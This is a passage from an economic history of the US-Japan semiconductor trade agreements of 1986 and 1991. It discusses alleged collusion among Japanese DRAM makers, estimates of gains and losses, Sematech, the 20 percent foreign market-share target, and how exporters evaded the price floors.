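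More troublingly, Japanese firms may have learned from the agreement to stop competing. In 1989 the economist Kala Krishna used the term "facilitating practice" for trade restrictions that help rival firms keep prices up without an explicit deal. A company that raises its price normally has to worry that competitors will make more and take its customers. It no longer has to worry if everyone's output is limited and everyone knows it. MITI also collected detailed figures on the companies' production, exports and prices, which would have made it easier to spot any company that raised output or cut prices.

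The high prices of 1988 do not show collusion, because every plant was full. The year 1989 is a better test, because demand weakened and plants had spare capacity. In the 1985 slump, memory makers had mostly kept producing and let prices collapse. In 1989, NEC scaled back its expansion of 1M output in July, and Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi each announced cuts of about 10 percent in September. US prices stayed well above the floors. The Japanese press wrote of a "coordination structure" among the companies.

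Flamm interviewed semiconductor executives in Japan that November and December, and they openly said they were cutting output to hold prices steady. When he asked one why he didn't cut prices to sell more, the man pointed through the window at a rival's headquarters and said the rival would match any price cut, and there would be no end to it. Another person told Flamm that managers from the big producers met informally, without government officials. Each company brought the same computer printout, which listed every firm's output and capacity by product.

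This evidence is anecdotal, as Flamm says, and much of it comes from people who would not be named. He had no reliable data on the gap between prices and marginal costs. Peter Reiss, the main discussant of his paper, pointed out that the analysis didn't explain how a cartel could hold together against unofficial trade in chips and new producers in Korea and Taiwan. DRAM production in 1989 was also no more concentrated than in earlier generations. Still, several large firms cut output in a weak market, which they had rarely done before, and Park's later estimates of their profit margins also point to collusion. There is a fairly strong case that some coordination continued after MITI stopped intervening directly.

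### Was it predation?

The SIA accepted that the Japanese firms were colluding but denied that the agreement had caused it. Like David Yoffie, it argued that the firms had sold DRAMs below cost to drive out the Americans and were now profiting from it. Its analysts dated the start of joint production cuts to late 1985, before the agreement and just as most American producers were leaving the market. They argued that the Japanese firms had passed some threshold of market power and began to use it at once.

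Flamm found that the timing doesn't fit this account. The first cuts, in July 1985, followed a politician's appeal, and most of the American firms gave up DRAMs only afterwards. Japanese exporters had also cut back under political pressure in 1981 and 1982, when their market share was much smaller. The record better fits a pattern in which Americans complained, the Japanese government put pressure on its firms, and the firms then cut back.

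Another difficulty with the predation story is that ruining rivals is profitable only if neither they nor new firms can easily enter the market once prices rise. Yet NMB Semiconductor, a Japanese newcomer with almost no experience of making memory chips, entered the DRAM business in the mid-1980s. Still, the big American firms did not return to DRAMs even at 1988 prices. Yoffie was right that re-entry was hard for them, whatever their reason for leaving.

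Roger Noll, another economist at the Brookings meeting, suggested a way to combine the two accounts. If Japanese firms expected Washington to respond to low prices by pressing Japan to restrict exports, selling below cost might be profitable, because the American government would in effect help them raise prices later. That expectation was plausible after 1982. But Noll offered this only as a model, and nobody at the meeting produced evidence that the companies had reasoned this way. Reiss added that Flamm's limited price data couldn't rule out predation either. Predation remains the least supported explanation, though nobody has disproved it.

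### Who gained and who lost

Japanese memory makers gained the most. Market analysts put their 1988 profits on 1M DRAMs alone at $1.2 billion. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown 2020) reports that some of them spent the money on research and plants for the next generation of chips. American trade policy thus helped fund the competition it was meant to restrain.

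Two American firms also did well, because they had never left the DRAM business. Analysts cited by the economist Laura Tyson in 1992 estimated that memory accounted for as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. Micron, the small firm whose complaint had helped to start the dispute, increased its sales sixfold between 1986 and 1988. In 1989 it earned almost 24 cents on every dollar of sales, about twice as much as Intel.

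The economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott estimated the overall effect in 1994. Irwin reports their figures and calls them back-of-the-envelope calculations.

| Group | Estimated effect of the agreement |
|---|---|
| US chip buyers | Loss of $1.2 billion |
| US chip producers | Gain of $260 million |
| Foreign chip producers | Gain of $835 million |
| US chip employment | About 2,300 more jobs |

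The buyers' loss is a loss of consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. American producers' gain offset part of this loss, leaving the United States about $940 million worse off. Foreign firms received roughly three-quarters of what producers gained. Under a duty, much of that money would have gone to the US Treasury. Each additional job in the chip industry cost chip buyers over $500,000.

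There may not even have been a net gain in jobs. Texas Instruments and Micron employed about 13,000 people in DRAM-related work. Arthur Denzau, an economist at Washington University in St Louis, made a rough estimate in 1988 that every job saved in DRAMs eliminated one in computer manufacturing.

American makers of chip-making equipment also had reason to dislike the agreement. An official of their trade association said in 1985 that Japanese orders were keeping US equipment firms alive and that American chipmakers were ordering nothing. Any guidance that discouraged Japanese firms from building plants hurt these suppliers, though the estimates don't list their losses separately.

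Hufbauer and Elliott estimate that nearly all the money buyers lost went to producers. Flamm found much more waste in a simulation of a full cartel, in which 14 firms build plants for the 1M DRAM expecting to compete, then start to collude. They cut back production after about 14 months instead of running their plants at capacity for five years. The chip's final price is $9.37 rather than $3.77. Buyers lose about $31.5 billion over the five years, while producers' profits rise by only $4.5 billion.

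Most of the difference is waste. The firms have already paid for plants that now stand partly idle, so the cost of those plants is spread over fewer chips, and lower output slows the firms' learning. Flamm calculates that a country buying 40 percent of the world's DRAMs should be willing to spend around $2 billion a year to prevent such a cartel.

Flamm treats these numbers as an upper bound, since the simulated cartel includes every producer and never breaks down. Any real cartel would have faced competition from Texas Instruments, Micron and a growing Korean industry. But the simulation shows why buyers' losses can be several times the usually quoted profits. Hufbauer and Elliott's estimate may therefore be too low if Japanese firms cut back as much as Flamm suspects.

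### Buyers try to make their own chips

Computer companies could have protected themselves by creating another supplier. In June 1989 Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor, LSI Logic, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) put up $50,000 each to start U.S. Memories, a consortium that would make DRAMs in the United States. IBM backed the plan. Each member had to buy a share of the output equal to half its equity share.

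The initial contributions to U.S. Memories were tiny. Flamm estimated that a firm had to spend $250 million to $500 million, mainly on research, before it could mass-produce the 1M DRAM, not counting the cost of a plant. U.S. Memories needed much more money and many more committed customers. Apple and Sun Microsystems, two large buyers of memory, would not promise to buy, and the project collapsed in January 1990.

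Buyers had good reasons to hold back. A new supplier would lower prices for everyone, including companies that had invested nothing, so each buyer had an incentive to let the others pay. Flamm thought this might justify public money. The timing was also bad, because companies had proposed the venture at the end of a shortage and had to commit to it during a glut.

Flamm found that the dates did not fit either of two accounts of Japanese producers' role in the failure of U.S. Memories. Some people in the American industry believed that the producers had deliberately flooded the market to kill the venture. The New York Times, noticing that Japanese firms had announced production cuts at about the time it failed, wrote that they were "acting much like a cartel". In fact, the Japanese makers had been cutting output since the late spring of 1989, and newspapers reported the latest cuts on 7 January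 1990, three days before the meeting at which the venture fell apart. One researcher had written that the Japanese press reported a plot, but couldn't point to any such reports when Flamm asked.

### The computer makers organise

The computer makers had more success in Washington, but for nearly two years after the first price floors, the SIA was the only industry group whose advice on chips counted with the US Trade Representative. The computer makers' losses were spread across many firms, and their trade associations could not easily complain because the American Electronics Association included chipmakers and the association for makers of computers and business equipment had Japanese members.

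That changed early in 1989, when the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project. It copied the SIA's methods. Chief executives did the lobbying themselves, and the group took positions only when its members agreed. The founders invited other computer companies to join for $50,000 each and named the semiconductor agreement as the group's first project.

In 1990 the SIA wanted the government to name Japan as a priority target for retaliation because foreign firms were still far from a 20 percent share of Japan's chip market. The computer makers objected, calling the idea "unnecessary and unwise" and saying that the agreement should not continue. The Trade Representative's office could no longer satisfy everyone by doing what the SIA wanted, so it told the two lobbies to settle the matter between themselves. The computer makers cared about the cost of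 memory and had little interest in the SIA's market-share target, as long as any sanctions didn't hurt them. The SIA could therefore keep its target by giving up the price floors, which made the compromise of October 1990 easy.

By 1990 the price floors were again affecting what computer makers paid, which gave them a stronger complaint against the floors. Bryan Johnson, who argued against renewal for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in January 1991 that DRAMs cost American computer makers 30 to 40 percent more than European ones. He cited a US price of $5.00 for a 1M chip, against $3.90 in Europe. This is rough evidence, because the gap between those prices is 28 percent, slightly below his range, and the European figure was an official minimum rather than what buyers paid. Still, it suggests that the "high-priced island" the captive producers had feared in 1986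 was real.

### Did the agreement revive American chipmaking?

In 1989 Japanese firms had 51 percent of the world chip market and American firms 35 percent. The American industry then recovered faster than almost anyone expected and regained the lead during the 1990s. Time credited new products, better manufacturing and protectionist trade policy. The agreement's defenders could point to its timing, since the long fall in American merchant firms' share of the world market ended in the mid-1980s. Investors also seem to have expected some benefit, because share prices of US merchant chipmakers rose unusually fast on several key dates in the dispute in 1986 and 1987.

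But the recovery happened mostly in products the price floors didn't cover. The merchant firms' share of the US market kept falling, from about 83 percent in 1986 to 70 percent in 1992, according to figures Irwin cites. The dollar, whose strength had made Japanese chips cheap for Americans, also fell sharply after 1985.

American firms' growth came from microprocessors and other complex chips, whose sales rose by more than 20 percent a year between 1988 and 1992, against about 7 percent for memory chips. Buyers can't replace one company's microprocessor with another's as easily as they can with DRAMs, so microprocessors have higher margins and less volatile prices. In Irwin's view, Japan's success in memory pushed American firms into a better business. If so, a policy that kept them in DRAMs might have harmed them.

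The recovery also weakens one of the main arguments for saving DRAMs. Many in the industry believed memory was a "technology driver", meaning firms learned to make advanced chips by mass-producing simple ones. Gilbert told the Brookings meeting that this was still unproven. By then most American firms had been out of DRAMs for seven years, and he judged their manufacturing technology to be as good as anyone's.

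The structure of the American industry also helped. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it too "fragmented", because it had many specialised firms while Japan had a few giants. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, Jeffrey Macher, David Mowery and David Hodges argued in 1998 that this fragmentation had aided the recovery. They also credited better manufacturing and more sophisticated designs. The fast-growing American personal computer industry provided demand for the kinds of chip that American firms designed.

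### Sematech

The government's other large intervention was Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 to improve manufacturing. Members paid 1 percent of their semiconductor sales, up to $15 million a year each, and the Defense Department added $100 million a year. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, concluded in 1992 that such a consortium could improve an industry's technological position.

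Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared Sematech members with other American semiconductor firms to test two hypotheses about the subsidy's effect. One was that Sematech committed its members to research they would otherwise have skimped on because rivals would copy the results. In that case, members' total research spending should have risen, and a subsidy could make sense. The other was that members were sharing work they had each been doing separately, in which case their spending should have fallen.

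Members' research spending fell by about $300 million a year, which supports the second hypothesis but weakens the case for the subsidy. If members were saving three times what the government paid in, they had every reason to fund Sematech themselves, and by 1996 they were carrying on without federal money. The estimate isn't firm, though. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a National Academies volume, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant.

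Doing the same research for less money is a gain, though Reason's *The First Semiconductor Trade War* treats the fall in research spending as a sign of failure. The article's stronger evidence against Sematech is a 1992 assessment, which it quotes, that the plant in Austin, Texas, only reproduced what private companies had achieved years before. Sematech probably saved its members some money, but it is hard to show that it did much more. Hart asks whether it helped American firms sell more chips in Japan, but does not claim that it did.

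Micron is the best evidence that the agreement had a lasting effect. In 1985 it was tiny and sold almost nothing but DRAMs, and high prices came just when it needed money to grow. By the early 2000s, according to Bown, it was one of four companies that supplied 80 percent of the world's DRAMs, and the only American one. The agreement explains only part of this success, because Micron also benefited from the dumping duties on 64K DRAMs, and the computer boom would have raised its sales anyway.

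## The 20 percent target for foreign chips in Japan

Washington gave up the price floors in 1991 but kept the other half of the 1986 agreement, Japan's undertaking to help foreign firms sell more chips in Japan. American chipmakers had set a target for this of 20 percent of the Japanese market, which foreign firms reached about a year and a half late. The two governments never agreed on whether Japan had promised that share, and at first they also disagreed on how to measure it.

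### Why the SIA wanted a number

The SIA's complaint rested on US firms' 11 percent share of the Japanese market, far below their share anywhere else. Japan had no import quotas and hardly any chip tariffs left to bargain away. If the obstacle was that big electronics groups bought from their own divisions and old partners, changing the law would not remove it. The SIA wanted to see sales, or as people put it at the time, "the cash registers must ring".

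The American industry had already tried agreements without a numerical target. In November 1982 the two governments agreed on broad principles, lower tariffs and the collection of shipment figures. Clyde Prestowitz of the Commerce Department called the agreement a "monument to clever drafting". A year later Japan agreed to encourage its chip users to give American suppliers more opportunities, and MITI's negotiator added a confidential note that the ministry would press the biggest buyers. Irwin judges this too weak to matter because the structure of the Japanese industry had not changed.

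American negotiators were embarrassed to ask for a market share because they thought it contradicted their belief in free trade. Prestowitz described talks in which the Japanese asked how much more the Americans wanted to sell and the Americans couldn't answer. Irwin thinks this overstates their reluctance. On 28 May 1986 in Tokyo, the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, asked MITI's minister outright for 20 percent.

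In the talks, the SIA estimated that its members could win 30 percent of an open Japanese market. Yeutter's deputy, Michael Smith, thought that was too much to aim for and told MITI that the share would be at least 20 percent. Ed Lincoln, an adviser at the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, wrote this account for the ambassador in January 1994 after talking to Glen Fukushima, a former US trade official.

### The side letter

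The 20 percent figure appeared in a secret letter, published as *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). The Japanese government wrote that it "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that, within five years, foreign companies would be supplying a little over 20 percent of Japan's chips, or more. It added that it "considers that this can be realized" and would welcome it. The outcome would depend on competition and on the efforts of foreign firms to sell, Japanese users to buy, and both governments to help.

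The letter covers companies with foreign owners, wherever they make their chips, so a chip that Texas Instruments made in Japan could count towards the 20 percent. It also covers all foreign companies, although only the Americans had asked for it. Bartl (1992) explains in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the governments wanted to avoid a clash with the GATT rule that a country must give all its trading partners the same treatment.

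The US government read the letter as a commitment. According to Lincoln's note, MITI's negotiator in 1986, Makoto Kuroda, had told the Americans repeatedly that the ministry would "take care of the problem" of market share, and US trade officials believed his word was binding, though the ministry was reluctant to make the promise explicit. Ronald Reagan announced tariffs on Japanese goods in March 1987 and named access to Japan's market among the "major provisions" that Japan had not enforced, in a statement published by the American Presidency Project.

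Tokyo maintained that it had agreed to support an American goal but had guaranteed nothing. The wording favours Japan, since its government recognised somebody else's expectation without promising to fulfil it. Kuroda's assurances would explain why the Americans felt cheated, but the evidence for them is an American official's second-hand recollection almost eight years later.

Keeping the letter secret made the quarrel worse. It let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but it hurt the Americans more, because they were holding Japan to a text they could not make public. The Financial Times printed part of the letter before the negotiators had finished, and a Washington trade newsletter published it in November 1988. Yet the US Trade Representative's office withheld it from other American agencies, and Irwin reports that this caused deep suspicion once the market-share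 commitment became one of the grounds for tariffs.

### What counted as foreign, and what counted as the market

The 1986 agreement did not define how to measure either foreign sales or the total market when calculating the foreign share. The biggest difficulty was captive output, the chips that firms made for their own use, which accounted for a quarter of Japan's chip consumption. The SIA counted it as part of the Japanese market but left it out of the American one. Irwin excludes it from the SIA's figures and gets a foreign share of nearly 20 percent, but this result is hard to reproduce. Removing a quarter of the market raises an 11 percent share only to about 15 percent, so Irwin's figure probably leaves out other sales too.

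Each government then chose its own method. Robert Carr, an analyst at the USITC, describes the differences in *Industry, Trade, and Technology Review* (1997). The Americans used figures from an industry statistics body, which excluded IBM's chips because IBM didn't sell them on the open market. MITI included the chips that IBM shipped to its Japanese subsidiary, which raised the foreign share, and left out many small Japanese buyers. Shortly before the 1986 agreement expired, Tech Monitor reported a foreign share of 13.1 percent by the American method and 17.9 percent by the Japanese one, both below the 20 percent target.

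In the 1991 agreement, the governments settled on two formulas for calculating the foreign share. Formula 1 left out purely captive sales in Japan and assigned each chip to the home country of the company that did the final assembly. Formula 2 included captive sales and classified chips by brand name. American officials announced only the Formula 1 results, while Japan announced both. The two methods now gave similar results, differing by less than a percentage point in the last quarter of 1995.

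The table uses the American count. The figures up to 1992 are from Irwin, and those for 1994 and 1995 are from two Los Angeles Times reports, *Kantor Hails Rise in Foreign Share of Computer Chip Sales in Japan* and *Foreign Share of Japan Chip Market Sets Record*. The last figure is from Carr.

| Quarter | Foreign share of Japan's chip market (percent) |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986 | 8.5 |
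| First quarter of 1987 | 9.0 |
| Third quarter of 1989 | 13.6 |
| First quarter of 1991 | 13.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2 |
| Third quarter of 1993 | 18.1 |
| Fourth quarter of 1994 | 23.7 |
| Second quarter of 1995 | 22.9 |
| Fourth quarter of 1995 | 29.6 |
| Second quarter of 1996 | 26.4 |

Differences of a point or so in the reported foreign share mean little. When the SIA recalculated its old figures with the 1991 formula, for instance, it got 14.7 percent for the second quarter of 1991. Revisions could be larger. Tech Monitor noted that Japan first reported 30.6 percent for the first quarter of 1996 and then cut it to 26.9 percent.

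By mid-1989 the five largest Japanese electronics firms were buying 20 percent of their chips abroad, and the overall foreign share stood at 13.6 percent that autumn. These results roughly matched the deal that MITI had offered early in 1986 and the SIA had turned down.

### The 1991 wording

The SIA wanted the next agreement to include the 20 percent figure, but Japan called any fixed share inappropriate. Japan agreed to include the figure in the published text, with a new deadline at the end of 1992, and in return the United States lifted the last of its 1987 tariffs.

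The 1991 agreement again recognised an American expectation, this time publicly, but the governments added that it was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The Americans had treated the secret 1986 figure as binding, so the new wording settled the legal question in Japan's favour, at least on paper. The new agreement also had no enforcement measures. Bartl thought renewed sanctions would hurt American electronics firms, which depended on Japanese parts, more than they would hurt Japan.

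Despite the disclaimer, the Americans acted as if 20 percent were a floor. In March 1992 the SIA published a report called "Headed towards Crisis" and demanded "immediate and decisive action". When the share fell to about 18 percent in 1993, the new US Trade Representative, Mickey Kantor, asked for emergency consultations.

### Why the foreign share rose

MITI had no power to make companies buy American chips, so it used surveys and persuasion. It asked firms for their purchasing plans, and by April 1992, 83 large chip users had filed detailed accounts of what they needed and how they bought it. The Electronic Industries Association of Japan (EIAJ), the chipmakers' trade body, set up a committee of chip users, initially with 57 companies. Japanese industry veterans remember the pressure with some bitterness. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"* attributes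 the result "solely" to the "painful procurement efforts" of Japanese users. It describes a buyer at a big car company complaining that he had to order the chips even if they ended up in the ocean.

That is an anecdote from people who resented the target, but the timing supports it. The foreign share was 14.4 percent at the end of 1991 and rose almost six points in the year before the deadline. It then fell in each of the next three quarters, to 19.6, 19.2 and 18.1 percent. Ordinary growth in demand for foreign chips would be unlikely to peak in the quarter of a diplomatic deadline, so it looks as if buyers brought purchases forward.

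Irwin says a weak Japanese economy drove the 1992 jump in the foreign share. This is possible if companies cut their orders from Japanese suppliers first. But in early 1992 Japanese officials were blaming the same weak economy for the share's failure to rise, so the economy doesn't explain much about the jump.

American firms also worked harder at selling. They opened 60 sales, development and testing centres in Japan during the 1986 agreement. They also competed for "design-ins", in which a manufacturer designs a supplier's chip into a product and then needs that chip for as long as it makes the product. The EIAJ counted 100 such projects with foreign firms in 1986 and more than 900 in 1995, though Carr notes that the sales may not have been large. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* credits such private alliances and joint ventures, rather than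 government targets, with raising US sales.

Private effort and official pressure are hard to separate, because Japanese companies offered many of the design-ins to show that they were cooperating, and the SIA said that the agreement had given its members the confidence to invest. Companies without a chip business to protect had not needed pressure. Sony and some others were already buying over 20 percent of their chips from US firms before 1986. This suggests that pressure mattered most for the conglomerates that made chips.

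Demand for microprocessors is the most disputed cause of the rise in the foreign share. US firms dominated these chips, so if Japan was buying more computers, the share would have risen anyway. Irwin cites the economists Fred Bergsten and Marcus Noland, who broke down sales in Japan by type of chip in 1993 and found little support for this explanation. Carr, writing four years later, thought the shift in demand was real. Unit shipments of computers in Japan more than tripled between 1991 and 1995, and US firms held nearly 75 percent of the Japanese microprocessor market.

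Bergsten and Noland were explaining the rise to 20 percent, while most of Carr's evidence covers later years. Carr also points out that Japanese companies were moving the production of cheap consumer electronics abroad. Those products used few American chips, so moving their production raised the foreign share. Suppose Japan uses 100 chips, 20 of them foreign. If factories using 10 Japanese chips move abroad, the foreign share rises to 22 percent even though Japan uses no more foreign chips than before.

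MITI's pressure therefore best explains the rise in 1992, and changes in what Japan made and bought best explain the later rise from 18 percent to well over 25 percent. Kantor's emergency consultations may also have helped the later rise, but Japan had no new deadline to meet.

Foreign firms from outside the United States, chiefly Korean makers of memory chips, also gained market share in Japan. They had about 0.1 percent of the market in 1985 and about 7 percent in 1995, when US firms had nearly 18 percent and all foreign firms together had 25.4 percent. The non-US firms accounted for roughly two-fifths of the increase in the foreign share between 1986 and 1995. Because the governments measured sales by value, memory chip prices also affected the foreign share. Early in 1996 it dropped by about three points as DRAM prices slumped, while the US share rose slightly.

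Sales of foreign chips in Japan grew from less than $1 billion in 1986 to about $9.4 billion in 1995. Had the foreign share stayed at 8.5 percent, 1995 sales would have been about $3.1 billion. The target could account for at most the difference of about $6 billion a year, and much of that surely came from the computer boom.

### Results or rules

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati coined "voluntary import expansion" for a deal in which a country agrees to import a certain amount, the counterpart of a voluntary export restraint. Trade negotiators had traditionally asked other countries to remove a tariff or a quota and then left buyers to make their own choices. Carla Hills, Kantor's predecessor, preferred that approach. She called the 20 percent figure "managed trade" and promised a policy of "process not results", but she did enforce the agreement.

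Advocates of targets, including Prestowitz, argued that negotiating over rules was the wrong approach in Japan. The formal barriers were gone, but foreign sales had not changed, and Japan's promises in 1982 and 1983 to open the market further had produced almost nothing. Both sides could check market share every quarter. The SIA also presented the target as temporary, arguing in 1990 that 20 percent was a "threshold" after which competition would set the foreign share without further targets.

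The SIA did not act on this last argument when it had the chance. After the foreign share reached 20.2 percent, a Texas Instruments spokesman said the industry would be happier with less government involvement. But the SIA quickly made clear that it was not giving up market-share targets, and some in the industry suggested a higher one.

Critics answered that market share isn't a reliable measure of whether a market is open, because it also depends on what sellers offer. In 1989 the EIAJ pointed out that consumer electronics makers bought 41 percent of the chips sold in Japan, and US firms hardly served them. To reach 20 percent without these buyers, US firms would need to supply 40 percent of the chips for computers and other equipment, and two-fifths of those sales were memory, which most US firms had abandoned. Japanese buyers also complained that American suppliers had served their American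 customers first during the 1987 boom. An association of American computer and office-equipment makers called the 20 percent figure "arbitrary at its inception in 1986".

A target also makes a government answerable for decisions it doesn't make. Japan's risk of sanctions depended on what its private companies bought and how hard American salesmen worked. To protect itself, MITI had to become more involved in companies' purchasing, even though the policy was meant to free the market. American firms, in turn, relied on the goodwill of Japanese conglomerates that were also their competitors. The Texas Instruments spokesman remarked that American firms were becoming "part of the keiretsu", the networks of affiliated companies that the SIA had blamed for keeping them out.

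The European Community also objected, complaining to GATT that the agreement gave US firms privileged access to Japan. A GATT panel ruled in 1988 that the access provisions did not break the equal-treatment rule. European chipmakers then asked in 1992 for their own target of 5 percent.

The critics are right that nobody showed what the foreign share would have been in an open market, so nobody could say that 20 percent was fair. But the target did change what companies bought, at least in 1992, which earlier promises without a number had not done.

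### The effect on later demands

The Clinton administration, which took office in 1993, held up the chip agreements as a model. Its commerce secretary, Ronald Brown, promised to extend such "results-oriented" agreements to other industries. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Strategy Toward Trade With Japan That Will Work* argues that the administration misread the record. In 1991 the two governments had expressly ruled out a guaranteed market share, but administration officials said Japan had guaranteed one under threat of retaliation.

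The administration soon passed up a deal of the kind it said it wanted. In January 1993 South Korea, facing dumping duties on its memory chips, offered "demonstrable and measurable results" in buying American chips and chipmaking equipment. Micron, which had brought the dumping case, preferred the duties. The Commerce Department sided with Micron, and the Trade Representative's office ignored the offer. The duties turned out to be small, between 0.74 and 7.19 percent.

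In Japan the agreement had the opposite effect, making another numerical target much harder to get. Lincoln told the ambassador that MITI had seen Kuroda's spoken assurances become the basis for American tariffs, and was now very wary of even hinting that it could change what companies bought. Lincoln himself doubted that numerical targets were achievable or wise, though he thought retaliation was important for making Japan keep its agreements. When the Americans protested about the falling share in 1993, a MITI official told the Wall Street Journal that Japan would "never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement".

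### What followed in 1996

The 1991 agreement expired on 31 July 1996. The SIA wanted another one, fearing that sales would fall back without it. The American Chamber of Commerce in Japan also favoured renewal, arguing that US firms had half of the chip market outside Japan but only 18 percent inside it. The EIAJ replied with a paper titled "Mission Accomplished". With the foreign share above 25 percent, it was difficult to argue that the target was still needed.

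Two days after the agreement expired, the negotiators agreed on a much weaker arrangement. The governments issued a joint statement that set no market-share goal and treated companies' own competitiveness as the main factor in their success. The SIA and the EIAJ signed a separate agreement to continue joint seminars and exhibitions and to collect market data. They had not settled on a formula for calculating shares by the end of the year, so the US government announced that it would continue to use Formula 1 unilaterally for the time being.

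Both sides claimed to have won. Clinton (1996), in *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Agreement*, said the deal met his goals of "transparency and monitoring". American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that the deal's vagueness reflected their success in breaking into Japan, while a senior MITI official expected attention to turn to barriers in other Asian countries. Japan got more of what it wanted, because the target was gone and the government was no longer responsible for what its companies bought.

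The two associations also founded a Semiconductor Council, open to the chip industry of any country that had abolished its chip tariffs or committed to doing so. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, the Council continued to review foreign market shares and design-ins and pass the figures to governments. In 1999 the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission replaced the two-country statement with a four-party one, according to the US government's Trade Compliance Center. Taiwan and China joined later, and officials from all six now meet every year to hear the industry's recommendations. The industry body, now called the World Semiconductor Council (2026), held its thirtieth meeting in Geneva in June 2026, and both the American and Chinese associations took part.

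## Monitoring, evasion and the 1987 sanctions

Japan had five years to reach the 20 percent target, but the United States put punitive tariffs on Japanese goods less than eight months after the two governments signed. It did so because foreign chips were selling slowly in Japan and because Japanese memory chips were still cheap in places like Hong Kong, where the Americans thought Japan had promised to stop dumping. Keeping that promise required finding out what private companies were charging in countries outside the agreement and getting those companies to charge more.

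### Who had the information

The companies reported figures to the Commerce Department for the DRAMs and EPROMs they sold in the United States. The department could revive the suspended dumping case if a company broke its undertaking. According to Irwin, dumping in the American market had stopped by early 1987.

For other products and other countries, companies reported to MITI. The form had 35 entries, from production and packaging costs to freight, rebates and the net price. For sales through an American subsidiary, MITI wanted the price paid by the first independent buyer, since a company could charge its subsidiary a high price and let the subsidiary sell cheaply. MITI could classify the figures as confidential, and the agreement gave the Americans no right to see them. The Americans had to bring their own evidence to demand consultations.

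The 14-day consultations could lead MITI to take "appropriate actions" under Japanese law, but only against cheap exports to the United States. For exports to other countries, its only duty was to "monitor, as appropriate". The Americans could point to the preceding words, "in order to prevent dumping", which Irwin thinks imply some responsibility.

The gap in the wording probably helped the two sides settle before the deadline, but it caused trouble almost at once. Washington treated cheap chips in Hong Kong as a broken promise, while Japanese exporters knew that their government had no stated duty to stop them. In April 1987, Japan gave the Americans a position paper claiming that it had taken "appropriate action", the phrase from the American half of the deal, to keep prices in third-country markets above cost. In trying to show goodwill, Japan had accepted Washington's reading, and the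 paper later became the main evidence against Japan in Geneva.

### A licence system built for something else

Japanese chip exporters already needed licences under the rules of COCOM, a committee through which Japan and its Western allies restricted sales of strategic technology to communist countries. In November 1986 MITI began using the licence applications to check prices as well. According to GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of a panel that later judged the system, the checks covered 16 markets, which took 97 percent of Japan's chip exports. When MITI found a price "extremely below costs", it told the company that it was concerned.

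Exporters quickly found ways around the checks. Contracts worth less than ¥1 million (about $6,500) needed no licence, so some exporters split large orders into small ones. In January 1987 MITI lowered the threshold to ¥50,000 (about $330). Applications almost doubled, and approval could take from a couple of weeks to several months. In February MITI began asking for extra documents because some traders seemed to be cheating through package deals.

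Failing to report a price, or reporting a false one, could bring six months in prison or a fine of ¥200,000. A company that truthfully reported a price below cost faced no penalty. Japan told the panel that MITI had never refused a licence because of the price and had no power to do so. The licensing delays may have been more effective than any formal power. Japan admitted that some exporters wrongly believed low prices were holding up their applications, and this belief helped MITI, which wanted higher prices.

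MITI once had stronger tools. When it limited exports of transistor radios to the United States in 1960, it could cancel the quota of any company that sold below the minimum price or sent radios through other countries. By 1962 manufacturers in Hong Kong were using Japanese transistors to make radios that sold in America for $6 less than Japanese ones, so MITI halted transistor exports to Hong Kong. According to Flamm, this almost started a trade war between Hong Kong and Japan, and within months MITI had replaced the ban with quantity limits.

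In 1986 MITI had no quotas to cancel. Japan had also ended its import quotas on chips and its largest research subsidies for the industry. Both had probably given companies reasons to stay on good terms with the ministry. Irwin writes that the companies' trade body felt MITI had abandoned it in the negotiations, which may explain why the companies were slow to follow the ministry's guidance. Each company also did best if its rivals raised their prices and it did not.

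### How cheap chips got around the floors

The price floors created the opportunity for evasion. When Japanese companies raised their prices in the United States, they sold less there, and the unsold chips pushed prices down in Japan. Brokers bought these chips and resold them in South-East Asia, where American buyers had started looking for cheaper supplies.

Irwin repeats "colorful stories" about traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car boot supposedly holds about 25,000 chips, so at a price gap of $2 a chip, one trip would be worth about $50,000. The stories are better evidence of the incentive to smuggle than of how many chips crossed the border.

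Other routes around the price floors were legal, such as Motorola's assembly of Toshiba chips in Malaysia and the plants that Japanese companies opened in the United States. The floors gave the companies another reason to build such plants. By 1981, NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu had all announced plans to make DRAMs in the United States, and they were already trying to calm American complaints. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba postponed expansions there in the slump of 1985. Washington had less reason to object to the American plants because they employed Americans.

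### Invoices from Hong Kong

The SIA complained in October 1986 that dumping in third countries was continuing. MITI issued a directive urging companies to stop, but prices stayed low. At the end of January 1987 the Reagan administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement.

The Commerce Department then compared prices in third countries with its estimates of fair value. It found that at the end of February, Japanese DRAMs were selling there at an average of 59.4 percent of fair value and EPROMs at 63.6 percent. These figures overstate how far prices were below cost, because fair value included an 8 percent profit and, if the department calculated it the same way as the price floors, relied on old cost data. For a mature chip whose cost was falling by 3 percent a quarter, a price at 59.4 percent of fair value would be about two-thirds of current cost. For a new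 chip whose cost was falling by 15 percent a quarter, the same price would be between 75 and 89 percent of current cost. Even with a generous correction, the average DRAM was selling below cost, as chips commonly did in a glut.

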